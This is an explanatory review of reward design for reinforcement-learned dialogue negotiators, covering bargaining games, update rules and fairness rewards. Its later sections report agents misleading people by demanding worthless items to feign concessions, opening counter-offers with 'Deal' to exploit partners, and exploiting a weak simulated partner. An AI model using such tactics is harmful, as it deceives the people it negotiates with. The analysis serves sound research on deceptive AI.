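# Reward design for dialogue negotiators trained by reinforcement learning

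## How is a negotiating agent trained from a reward?

A dialogue negotiator is a language model that bargains in ordinary conversation, over a price or over who gets what. Researchers often train such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a number for the result (the reward), and shifts towards whatever brought a higher number. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) rewarded an agent only for the points it won for itself. It beat its simulated training partner by 7.1 points to 4.2 and reached a deal in 90% of negotiations. With people, it reached a deal in 67% and scored lower than they did, 4.3 to 5.0.

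### Two bargaining games

Much of the research on these agents uses one of two tasks. In DealOrNoDeal, built by Lewis and colleagues, two parties see the same pile of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must divide it by chatting. Each party has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pile. In one published dialogue, the pile held one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 to the human, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The book was worth 6 to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The agent got the book and the hat, and the human got the balls, so the deal had a utility (its worth to one party) of 10 for the agent and 6 for the human.

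Once one party signals a deal, each side separately enters the split it believes they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score 0. The parties may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score 0. The rules for drawing the values guarantee that some split gives both sides more than 0, so both could always have scored more than they do in a walkaway (a negotiation that ends without a deal because a party leaves or the turns run out). People still walk away from some negotiations. Of the 5,808 dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected from paid online workers, about 80% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0.

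The other task, CraigslistBargain, is closer to everyday haggling. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) took real postings from the classified-ads site Craigslist and asked pairs of people to play buyer and seller. Both see the description and the listing price, and the buyer also gets a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. They talk freely, and either can make a formal offer for the other to accept or reject, or end the task without a deal by quitting. In one example, the seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245, and they settle on $225 with delivery included.

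The two games test somewhat different skills. In DealOrNoDeal the parties value the items differently, so a good negotiator can find splits that are worth more in total. In CraigslistBargain the score depends only on the price, not on extras such as free delivery, so any gain for the buyer is an equal loss for the seller.

### The training loop

Training starts with imitation. Lewis and colleagues turned each recorded dialogue into two examples, one from each party's perspective, and trained a neural network to predict the next word from the item values and the conversation so far. The network also learned to predict the final split. It wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it compromised too readily. This is not so surprising, because imitation training (also known as supervised learning) teaches a model to say what a person would probably say next, regardless of how many points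 are at stake.

The researchers then make two copies of the imitation model, which Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) call Alice and Bob in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*. Alice is the learner and Bob is the simulated partner. The researchers freeze Bob, which means they keep its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) fixed.

The two copies receive a fresh scenario and take turns. The learner draws its words at random, according to the probabilities its network assigns, so it might ask for the hat in one run of a scenario and the whole pile in another. New tactics come from this variation. When the dialogue ends, a program calculates the reward from the deal. An own-utility reward is the learner's own points. Training then adjusts the learner's parameters slightly, making the words the learner used more probable if the reward was above average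 and less probable if it was below.

The loop then repeats with another scenario. He et al. ran it for 5,000 dialogues and Lewis et al. for 4,086. Lewis et al. also added one round of imitation after every four reinforcement updates to keep the learner's language close to human language.

### The update rule

The rule behind that small adjustment is older than any of these agents. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the name REINFORCE. For a negotiation it looks like this:

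θ ← θ + η · Σᵢ (r − b) · ∇ log p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, c)

- θ stands for the learner's parameters, and the arrow means "replace the old value with".
- η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step.
- aᵢ is the i-th word the learner produced, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁ is what came before it, and c is the scenario.
- p is the probability that the learner gave to that word at that point.
- ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the word becomes more probable.
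- r is the reward for the finished negotiation.
- b is the baseline, here the average reward over the dialogues so far.

The sum runs over every word the learner produced. (He and colleagues print a minus sign before η. Raising the reward takes a plus sign, as in Williams's original.)

Suppose the learner has been averaging 6 points, so the baseline b is 6. A deal worth 8 gives r − b = 2, and all of the learner's words in that dialogue become a little more probable. A deal worth 5 gives −1 and makes them a little less probable. A walkaway gives −6 and reduces their probability much more. Without the baseline, the deal worth 5 would make the learner's words more probable, as would any deal that earned points, because rewards in DealOrNoDeal are never negative.

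Williams proved that the average update points towards higher expected reward whatever the baseline, provided the baseline does not depend on the words being scored. In experiments, a baseline that followed recent rewards could make learning much faster. Adding 5 points to every outcome, including walkaways, therefore leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, but adding them only to deals changes it by widening the gap in reward between a poor deal and no deal.

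Developers now often train large language models with a related rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO has the model attempt the same scenario several times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, rather than using a running average over all scenarios, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

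Comparing attempts at the same scenario suits bargaining, because 5 points may be a good result with one pile of items and a poor one with another. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attempts per scenario. If four fail with a reward of 0 and four close with a reward of 0.6, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.3. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every word in the successful attempts a weight of +1 and every word in the failures a weight of −1. If all eight fail with a reward of 0, every weight is 0 and the reward does not change the model.

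The rest of the loop is broadly similar to the 2017 version. Bergemann and colleagues still begin with imitation, but the dialogues come from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiating with itself, and the frozen partner is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, skip the imitation stage because the Gemma 4 models they train can already hold a conversation. Their learner is always the seller, and it bargains over contracts of 7 to 10 terms with two frozen buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Both teams also penalise the learner for drifting too far from its starting model, which serves roughly the same purpose as the extra rounds of imitation in 2017.

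### One number for a whole conversation

In all of these systems, the reward arrives once, when the negotiation is over. An average human dialogue in DealOrNoDeal has about 50 words, roughly half from each side, so the learner's 25 or so words share a single reward. If the learner opens with a clumsy demand but recovers and gets a good deal, the update reinforces the clumsy demand too. Williams described this as spreading credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps, and found that learning from one reward per episode was especially slow. Training still works because, over thousands of dialogues, clumsy openings are followed by bad outcomes more often than good ones. Lewis and colleagues also multiplied the reward by 0.95 for each step back from the end, so a word 14 steps before the end counts about half as much as the last one.

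Rewarding each turn requires someone to decide what a good turn looks like. Tabacof and Joglekar avoid per-turn rewards because they would need either a judge or a rule of thumb about when to concede, and both would build in the strategy that the agent is supposed to discover.

A single final number also leaves out much of what happened in the negotiation. In DealOrNoDeal, the learner can get the same 0 whether the counterpart walked away in disgust or the two sides agreed happily and then entered different splits. An own-utility reward doesn't reflect whether the other party felt cheated, unless that changes what the party does next.

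### Why the partner stays frozen

Training depends heavily on the simulated partner, which Lewis and colleagues froze because they found that updating both copies of the model made the dialogues drift away from human language. This probably happened because the points depend only on the final split, so if both copies can change, they can earn as many points with a private code as with English. A frozen partner can respond sensibly only to language like that in its training data, so the learner has to stay close to that language.

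Bergemann and colleagues give three reasons for training against a fixed opponent. The same behaviour earns the same reward on average, so it is easier to tell what helped. Two models that adapt to each other can settle into degenerate habits. And GPT-4.1 already makes ambitious opening offers and measured concessions, so it bargains well enough to be worth practising against.

The drawback is that the learner's only experience of what a counterpart will tolerate comes from a fixed model. If the partner tends to accept a demand the fifth time the learner makes it, training will reinforce repeating the demand. Kwon and colleagues also point out that as the learner explores, it makes moves unlike anything in the partner's training data, and the partner's replies to those moves are poor feedback. Their conference slides include a dialogue in which their self-interested agent demands the entire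 pile turn after turn, while the other side keeps repeating a more modest proposal. Both finish with 0 points, though the agent would have earned 10 if the other side had accepted its demand.

### How to score a negotiator

That dialogue is a good test for any measure of success, because some of the usual ones ignore it completely.

The most direct measure is the agent's own score, averaged either over all negotiations, with each failure counted at the no-deal payoff (0 in DealOrNoDeal), or over agreed deals only. Suppose a mild agent closes all ten of its negotiations at 6 points each, while a tough agent closes five of ten at 8 points each. The tough agent leads 8 to 6 over agreed deals but trails 4 to 6 over all negotiations, so reporting only the average over agreed deals would make the worse negotiator look better. The tough agent would have to close three quarters of its negotiations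 to match the mild agent's overall average. If the tough agent fails mostly in hard scenarios, its average over agreed deals may also be inflated because it covers mostly easy ones.

The joint score is the sum of both parties' scores. If the mild agent's counterparts also earn 6 points per deal and the tough agent's earn 5, the average joint scores over all ten negotiations are 12 and 6.5. The joint score is of little use for comparing prices in CraigslistBargain, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

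The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Lewis and colleagues count a deal only when both sides enter the same split, so a misunderstanding lowers the rate just as a walkaway does. A higher rate is not always better. In half of Bergemann and colleagues' test scenarios, no price suits both sides because the buyer's reservation price (the most the buyer will pay) is below the seller's (the least the seller will accept). An agent that closes a deal in one of these scenarios has made a mistake, and Bergemann and colleagues report them separately.

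A deal is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off. With the book, the hat and the three balls from earlier, no split that gives the agent a ball is Pareto-optimal, because a ball is worth nothing to the agent and 2 points to the human. A Pareto-optimal deal can still be unfair. Giving the human everything qualifies, because every item has some value to the human, but the human scores 10 points and the agent 0. Lewis and colleagues compute the percentage of Pareto-optimal deals over agreed deals only, so an agent can raise it while causing more negotiations to end without a deal.

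Tabacof and Joglekar include failures in their main score for a similar reason. An agent's average over closed deals can rise while its overall result falls. They scale utility from 0 to 1 and score a no-deal as −0.3. With that penalty, the mild agent from the example scores 0.6 and the tough one 0.25, a wider gap than if a no-deal counted as 0. He et al. set the reward for a no-deal at −1, which would widen the gap further.

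## How do different rewards rank the same deals?

Take the pile from the published dialogue again. The book is worth 6 points to the agent and 3 to the counterpart (the party on the other side), the hat 4 and 1, and each of the three balls 0 and 2. There are 16 ways to divide the pile, and three of them are enough to separate most of the rewards that researchers have used:

- Deal A: the agent takes the book and the hat. The agent scores 10 and the counterpart 6.
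- Deal B: the agent takes only the book. The agent scores 6 and the counterpart 7.
- Deal C: the agent takes everything. The agent scores 10 and the counterpart 0.

If the talks fail, the agent and its counterpart both score 0. The agent sees only its own values, but the program that calculates the reward has both sides' values, so a developer can base the reward on either score or both. In the table, x is the agent's score and y is the counterpart's.

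| Reward | Formula | Deal A (10, 6) | Deal B (6, 7) | Deal C (10, 0) | No deal (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | x | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Own utility plus half the other's | x + 0.5y | 13 | 9.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Joint utility | x + y | 16 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Minus the difference | −abs(x − y) | −4 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, a = b = 0.75 | x − a·max(0, y − x) − b·max(0, x − y) | 7 | 5.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
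| Smaller gain (egalitarian) | min(x, y) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of gains (Nash) | x·y | 60 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The rows use different units, so scores can be compared only within a row. The table omits the length reward defined by He et al. because it ignores the terms of the deal. This reward equals the number of messages in the dialogue, so deal C after twelve messages scores higher than deal A after six.

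### Adding the counterpart's points

An own-utility reward gives deals A and C the same 10 points. The balls are worth nothing to the agent, so leaving them to the counterpart doesn't change its reward. It will learn to leave them only if demanding them makes the training partner refuse more often.

The simplest remedy is to add a multiple of the counterpart's score, so that the reward becomes x + αy. Laroche and Genevay (2017), in *The Negotiation Dialogue Game*, call α the cooperation parameter. A player is an antagonist, who gains when the other side loses, if α is negative, self-centred if it is zero, and cooperative if it is positive. The game is zero-sum when both players have α = −1, and they always receive the same reward when both have α = 1.

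In the example, deal C falls below deal B once α passes 4/7, or about 0.57. Deal B overtakes deal A only when α passes 4, meaning the counterpart's points count more than four times as much as the agent's own. This is because moving from A to B gives the counterpart the hat, which is worth 4 points to the agent and 1 to the counterpart.

Laroche and Genevay had in mind tasks such as scheduling an appointment, so their x is the benefit of agreeing minus the cost of the chosen slot. Failing to agree gives a reward of 0. If the players leave with different slots in mind, each incurs the cost of a slot without the benefit of a meeting, which is worse than no deal for any player who isn't an antagonist. In DealOrNoDeal, failing to agree and leaving with mismatched deals both give 0.

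Setting α = 1 gives the joint-utility reward. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used it for agents that divide peppers, cherries and strawberries, and called these agents prosocial. The sum of the two agents' points is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it most, as in deal A. But the reward ignores how the points are divided, so a split of 10 and 0 scores the same as one of 5 and 5.

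Adding the two parties' scores achieves very little when they are negotiating only over price. In CraigslistBargain, He and colleagues give the buyer a utility of 1 at the buyer's target price and the seller a utility of 1 at the listing price. Both get 0 at the midpoint, and utility is linear in price. For the television listed at $275 with a target of $192, the midpoint is $233.50. The sale at $225 is therefore worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller, and the two utilities sum to zero at every other price too. Since y = −x, the reward x + αy equals (1 − α)x. A positive α below 1 shrinks the reward for a better price without changing which price is best. At α = 1, every price earns the same reward, so the agent can learn only whether to close a deal.

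### Penalising inequality

He and colleagues also trained agents on a fairness reward equal to the negative of the absolute difference between the two utilities. This reverses the order of deals A and B, because B leaves a gap of 1 point and A a gap of 4. The reward depends only on the gap, not on how high the scores are. If the agent takes the hat and the balls and the counterpart takes the book, they score 4 and 3. The reward is then −1, the same as for deal B, even though deal B is better for both of them.

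More seriously, this reward scores a walkaway above any unequal deal, because a walkaway leaves both sides with 0, which is perfectly equal. None of the 16 splits in this scenario gives the two sides equal points, so an agent with this reward alone would do best by never agreeing to anything. The developer has to add a separate, large enough penalty for failure. On raw points, the −1 that He and colleagues use would only bring a walkaway level with deal B and would still leave it above deal A.

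A gentler approach keeps the agent's own score in the formula and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed this formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* to explain how people behave in settings such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a purely self-interested responder would accept any positive offer. In experiments, most proposers offer 40 to 50%, and responders often reject low offers.

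Fehr and Schmidt accounted for this with two weights, a for how much a player dislikes being behind and b for how much the player dislikes being ahead. They assumed that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (b ≤ a), and that b is at least 0 but less than 1. At b = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the gift costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two. At b = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to narrow the gap, which Fehr and Schmidt found very implausible.

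In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) turned this description of people into a training reward. Setting both weights to 0 gives the own-utility reward, and they label a = b = 0.75 "fair". Under the fair reward, deal A scores 10 − 0.75 × 4 = 7, deal B scores 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 5.25, and deal C scores 10 − 0.75 × 10 = 2.5. All three score higher than no deal, so they are worth closing without an extra penalty.

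This version of fairness still ranks deal A above the more equal deal B, and no weights within Fehr and Schmidt's limits would reverse that order. Deal B wins only if 6 − a is greater than 10 − 4b, which requires b to be greater than 1 + a/4, but their limits keep b below 1. Someone who wants an agent to choose the most equal deal even when it is wasteful needs a different formula.

The value 0.75 is also high by human standards. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found average weights of 0.467 for being behind and 0.331 for being ahead. With those weights, deal A scores about 8.7, deal C 6.7 and deal B 5.5, so an agent with average human weights would prefer taking everything in deal C to accepting deal B. A counterpart with a = 0.467 would prefer walking away, which is worth 0, to deal C, where getting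 nothing while the agent gets 10 is worth about −4.7.

Chawla and colleagues also list an "envious" setting, with a = 0 and b = −1, which they did not use in their experiments. It rewards the agent for being ahead, giving deal C 20 points and deal A 14. Fehr and Schmidt believed that people who like being ahead exist, but left them out of their model because they have virtually no effect on the outcomes of the games it covers.

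### Rules from bargaining theory

The last two rows of the table come from a much older question, which is what two sensible bargainers ought to agree on. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Instead of proposing a formula, he listed conditions that a reasonable answer should meet:

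- No other available outcome is better for both sides.
- If the situation is symmetrical, both sides gain the same.
- Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen anyway leaves the answer unchanged.

Nash also treated the units of utility as arbitrary, so multiplying all of one person's values by 3 doesn't change the chosen outcome. He proved that the only rule that fits is to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, (x − dx)(y − dy), where dx and dy are what the two sides get without a deal. Both are 0 in the example, so the product is x·y.

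The proof starts by rescaling both sides' utilities, whose units are arbitrary, so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). The gains in any available outcome then add up to at most 2. If they added up to more, a lottery with a small enough chance of that outcome and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1. Nash counts lotteries as available outcomes, so this would contradict 1 being the largest product. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one edge on the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in that square were available, (1, 1) would be the only outcome meeting the first two conditions. Removing the unavailable points doesn't change the answer, so (1, 1) is also the answer to the original problem.

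In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap goods. Under his solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. As part of the swap, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. Maximising the product therefore gives up a little total value to help the person who gains less.

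The egalitarian solution goes further and ranks deals only by the smaller gain. The economist Saglam traces it to the philosopher John Rawls and credits Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, with its formal characterisation. In the example, deals A and B tie at 6. The extra 4 points that the agent gets from deal A don't affect the ranking, because the counterpart has the smaller gain.

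When the parties bargain over money alone, the two rules favor the same deal. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) trained an agent to sell a used car. The seller can't go below $12,500 and the buyer can't go above $13,500, so they have a surplus of $1,000 to divide. Both the smaller gain and the product of the gains are highest at $13,000, where each side gains $500.

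Shea and Yu used the smaller of the two parties' gains as the reward, but made it negative if the agent got less than its egalitarian share. They wanted the agent to aim for an even split and, if it missed, to err in its own favour. With a $1,000 surplus and no-deal payoffs of 0, a seller who gains $600 and leaves the buyer $400 scores +400, and one who gains $400 scores −400. But a seller who gains $499 scores −499, and one who gives away the whole surplus scores 0. Below the even split, the agent therefore scores higher by conceding more, which is almost certainly undesirable.

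A solution from bargaining theory can also favor a different outcome when it is used as a training reward. Suppose the two sides toss a weighted coin. With probability 5/9 they agree on deal A, and otherwise the agent takes only the hat, which gives scores of 4 and 9. Each side then averages 7.33, more than the 6 that the worse-off side gets from deal A or B, so an egalitarian who allows lotteries would choose the coin. In training, however, each finished dialogue is scored separately. If the reward is the smaller gain, deal A earns 6 and the hat-only deal earns 4, for an average of 5.1. Always agreeing on deal A earns 6, so the agent would learn to avoid the coin, even though the coin is fairer and gives the worse-off side more on average.

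### Is a point worth the same to both sides?

Adding or comparing two people's scores assumes a common scale. In DealOrNoDeal, each side's values add up to 10 over the whole pile, which provides that scale, but the two people may not care equally about a point. Lewis and colleagues paid their workers $0.15 per dialogue plus $0.05 for a maximal score, so a worker had no direct financial reason to prefer 7 points to 6.

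Suppose the rules made the counterpart's values add up to 50 instead of 10. The items and the counterpart's preferences stay the same, but deal A is now worth 30 to the counterpart, deal B is worth 35, and deal C is still worth 0.

| Reward | Best of the three deals, counterpart's total = 10 | Best of the three deals, counterpart's total = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Own utility | A and C tie | A and C tie |
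| Own utility plus half the other's | A | A |
| Joint utility | A | B |
| Minus the difference | B | C |
| Fehr-Schmidt, a = b = 0.75 | A | C |
| Smaller gain | A and B tie | A |
| Product of gains | A | A |

Two rewards meant to make the agent fair now favour the deal in which it takes everything, because a score of 10 to 0 counts as more equal than 10 to 30. The reward that adds half the counterpart's score still favours deal A here, but it would favour deal B if the counterpart's total exceeded 80. Of the rewards that use both scores, only the product ranks the deals the same way whatever the counterpart's total, because changing that total multiplies every product by the same number.

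The problem also occurs in a published game. In Cao and colleagues' game, each item has a value between 0 and 10, and the agents' totals can differ. In one of their published transcripts, five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry are worth 76 points in total to one agent and 57 to the other. A pepper is worth 8 to each agent, so the joint score is the same whoever gets the peppers. If each agent's values are rescaled to total 10, a pepper is worth about 1.05 to the first agent and 1.40 to the second, so the joint score is highest only if the second agent gets all the peppers.

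*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two ways to interpret utilities. In the first, which goes back to Nash, utilities represent only each person's own preferences, so adding two people's utilities is meaningless. In the second, of which Kalai's work is the leading example, utilities measure willingness to pay, which puts both people on a single scale. Willingness to pay suits a price negotiation, but a joint-utility reward based on it favours whoever would pay more for an item, and that person may simply have more money.

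Rachmilevitch also gives a reason to see the product as a compromise between maximising the sum and equalising the gains. Among rules for two bargainers whose outcomes don't depend on the choice of units and don't jump when the available deals change slightly, only Nash's rule, which maximises the product, always gives each side at least the smaller of what it would get from the other two.

As a training reward, though, the product avoids the problem of units only within a single scenario. If the counterpart's values are five times as large in one scenario as in another, the rewards are also five times as large, and REINFORCE makes correspondingly larger updates. GRPO largely avoids this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same scenario.

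### What does each side get without a deal?

Measuring gains requires a starting point as well as a unit. In DealOrNoDeal both sides start from 0, but real bargainers often have alternatives. Suppose the counterpart has another offer worth 5 points. Its gain is then only 1 from deal A and 2 from deal B, while the agent's gains remain 10 and 6. The product of the two sides' gains is now 10 for deal A and 12 for deal B, which reverses their order. Ranking by the smaller of the two gains also favours deal B, by 2 to 1. Deal C would leave the counterpart 5 points worse off than walking away.

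The other formulas in the table compare final scores, so the outside offer doesn't change their values for the three deals. Fehr and Schmidt chose equal payoffs as the fair reference point because participants enter the laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random, but they added that what people compare themselves with is ultimately an empirical question. Their reasoning applies well to two strangers with randomly assigned values for hats and balls, but less obviously to a car dealer and a customer.

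Outside a simulation, the agent usually has to estimate the other side's alternatives. Shea and Yu's seller agent estimates the surplus as the range from its own latest offer down to the buyer's latest offer or its own reservation price, whichever is higher. A buyer who concedes slowly can therefore lower the price that the agent treats as fair.

The value given to no deal also determines how much risk an agent should take. Suppose the counterpart is certain to accept deal B, and the agent can hold out for deal A at the risk of a walkaway worth 0. With an own-utility reward, deal A is worth 10 and deal B is worth 6, so holding out raises the expected reward if the counterpart accepts deal A more than 60% of the time. The threshold is 70% for the product, 75% for the Fehr-Schmidt reward and 81% for joint utility. With the smaller gain as the reward, holding out never raises the expected reward,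 because deal A is worth no more than deal B.

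## What did agents learn when rewarded only for their own points?

Agents rewarded only for their own points learned to demand more and to hold out for it. In the 2017 experiments by Lewis and colleagues, this strategy worked very well against the simulated partner. With people, more negotiations failed, and the agents scored slightly fewer points than agents trained without reinforcement learning.

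### Four agents

Lewis and colleagues compared four agents on DealOrNoDeal. The reinforcement agent is the imitation agent after further training with a reward for its own points. The planning agent is trained without reinforcement learning and uses points only to choose each reply, by simulating how the conversation might continue. The combined agent uses both reinforcement learning and planning.

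At each turn, the planning agent drafts ten replies. It simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each draft, writing both sides itself, and sends the draft that earns it the most points on average. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a counterpart who offers one book and wants everything else. If the agent accepts, it gets 1 point. If it refuses and asks for all three hats, the counterpart doesn't walk out in either of the example's two simulations. It agrees in one, which gives the agent 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, which gives 6. The average is 7.5, so the agent refuses.

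All four agents then bargained in new scenarios with the imitation model, which had also been the simulated partner in training, and with paid online workers. The researchers told the workers they were chatting with other people, and few seemed to realise they weren't.

| Agent | Points against simulator | Agreement with simulator | Points with people | Agreement with people | Points per agreed deal with people |
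|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Combined | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

A failed negotiation counts as 0 points in every column except the last. The figures come from the preprint. Lewis and colleagues published the paper in September 2017 under a slightly different title. Lewis gives the same average scores in the slides *Deal of No Deal?*.

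### Did the reward at least raise the agent's own score?

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the simulator but lowered it by 0.4 with people. Adding reinforcement learning to the planning agent also lowered its score with people, from 5.2 to 4.6.

Lewis and colleagues write that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform imitation agents in negotiations with people. This is true if only agreed deals are counted, where the reinforcement agent averaged 6.4 points and the imitation agent 6.2. It is also true of the margin by which people outscored the agent, which shrank from 1.1 points to 0.7. The combined agent even outscored people, 4.6 to 4.2. But it scored no more than the imitation agent had, and it came out ahead only because people scored 1.6 points less against it than the 5.8 they averaged against the imitation agent. The reward was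 the agent's own points, with 0 for a failed negotiation, and by that measure reinforcement learning lowered the agent's score both times.

The differences in score are small, though, and Lewis et al. give no margins of error. If each agent had about 250 conversations with people, one for each test scenario, chance could produce a difference of roughly 0.6 points between two agents. It is therefore safer to conclude that the 1.7-point gain didn't carry over to people than that reinforcement learning hurt performance. The combined agent's agreement rate of 57.2% is much too low to be due to chance, and He et al. (2018) also found low agreement with people.

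The reinforcement agent's problem seems to have been that it learned to take points from a partner that gives way, and people mostly didn't give way. In agreed deals, the simulator averaged 6.2 points with the imitation agent but only 4.7 with the reinforcement agent, while people averaged 7.6 and 7.5. The human averages probably overstate slightly how well people did, because they exclude people who were offered poor terms and walked away.

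The planning agent pursued the same points and relied on the same simulator of the other side, yet it scored 5.2 with people, the best result of the four. This is probably because it can only choose among ten replies drafted by a model of human speech, so it can't be much tougher than a person plausibly would be. Reinforcement learning changes which replies the model is likely to produce, so it can exploit the simulator's weaknesses much more thoroughly. If that is right, part of the problem for the agent trained by reinforcement learning was how hard it optimised against a poor simulator of people, and pursuing its own points less aggressively would have helped.

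### How the agents bargained

Agents rewarded only for their own points often repeated the same demand turn after turn, sometimes in new words. In one conversation from Lewis's slides, the agent wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person negotiating with it said they needed at least two balls and the book, then asked whether the agent was reading their messages, and finally declared that there was no deal.

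The combined agent also had longer negotiations with people, averaging 7.2 turns compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that it accepted offers more slowly. The rules may explain part of the difference, because the parties could formally give up only after ten turns, so an agent that failed to reach a deal more often would have more long conversations.

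Holding out sometimes helped both sides, as in the negotiation over one book, one hat and three balls that ended in deal A. The combined agent asked for the book and the hat. The person refused and proposed taking only the book, which would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4. The agent replied "Ok" but then asked for the book and the hat again. The person checked that they would get all the balls and accepted, which gave the agent 10 points and the person 6. Such deals help to explain why 82.4% of the combined agent's deals with people were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66.2% of the imitation agent's. When negotiations that ended without a deal are included, the combined agent did slightly worse, reaching Pareto-optimal deals in about 47% of its negotiations, compared with 51% for the imitation agent.

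That "Ok" is an example of another habit. The combined agent often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the recorded human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come near the end, and the other side rarely bargains further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned this pattern and used the words of agreement to make its own offer more likely to succeed. This tactic works only on a partner trained on the same data. It may also have caused misunderstandings, since a person who reads "Deal" could reasonably enter the previous offer as the agreed split. Lewis and colleagues don't report conflicting entries separately from walkaways, so such misunderstandings may account for some of the missing agreements.

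The reward may not be the only cause of such incoherent messages. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, attribute them partly to the network writing one word at a time, with no plan for what the message should mean. The same parameters also control what the agent says and how it says it, so an update meant to improve the bargaining can damage the language. Their new model first chooses one of 50 learned message types and then puts it into words, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice. Even before any reinforcement learning, the new model averaged 6.75 points against the older design, compared with 5.33 for a second copy of the older design. So the original imitation agent bargained poorly partly because of its architecture, not just because it copied people.

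Poor English is unlikely to explain why people walked away. Lewis and colleagues checked the messages their model hadn't copied from the training data and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent when read in isolation. They also measured how highly each agent ranked the message a person had actually sent among 2,083 human messages. The reinforcement agent ranked it about 518th on average and the imitation agent 522nd, so they predicted people almost equally well. The planning agent ranked it 844th, yet people reached deals with it more often than with the reinforcement agent.

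### Did the agents learn to deceive?

In another published dialogue, the pile held four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the combined agent, and the other items were worth nothing to it. Each book was worth 1 point to the person, and the hats and ball were worth 2 each.

The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball wouldn't give them anything. The agent then said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored the maximum of 10, and the person scored 6.

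The opening demand included four books that the agent had no use for. Dropping them gave the person 4 points and took none from the agent, but it looked like a compromise. Lewis and colleagues found many similar cases and concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. They add that deceit, which children learn relatively late, requires forming hypotheses about what someone else believes.

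Whether this description is right depends partly on what deception means. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews a long disagreement among philosophers. Some hold that deceivers must intend to create a false belief, while others think that causing or maintaining one can be enough. The paper's proposed measure, belief misalignment, concerns only the effect, comparing what the listener believes with the truth after each message.

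By that standard, the demand for the books was probably deceptive. Suppose the person first thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent values the books, then raises this to 80% after the demand. The agent doesn't value them at all, so the person's belief has moved further from the truth. Counting false statements would miss this, because the agent only made an offer. The person came closest to making a false statement in the dialogue, since the ball was worth 2 points to them.

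There is much less evidence of intent. The combined agent has no explicit model of what the person believes. It sends the reply that leads to the most points in its simulations, so it can choose a misleading reply without forming any hypothesis about those beliefs. Asking for the books may not even have been a tactic, since a reward based only on the agent's own points is the same with or without them, and asking for "everything else" is an easy way to phrase an offer.

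Lewis and colleagues have a reason to attribute the deception to the reward. People were generally honest in the recorded dialogues, so they expected deceptive messages to be improbable for an agent that imitates people but potentially useful to one rewarded for points. An obvious test would be to count how often the imitation agent also demands worthless items, and check whether the agents rewarded for points do so more when conceding those items later earns them more points. Without those counts, we can say that the agents made misleading demands, but not that they intended to mislead. Lewis's slides describe the models as "apparently deliberately deceptive", which is a stronger claim than the examples support.

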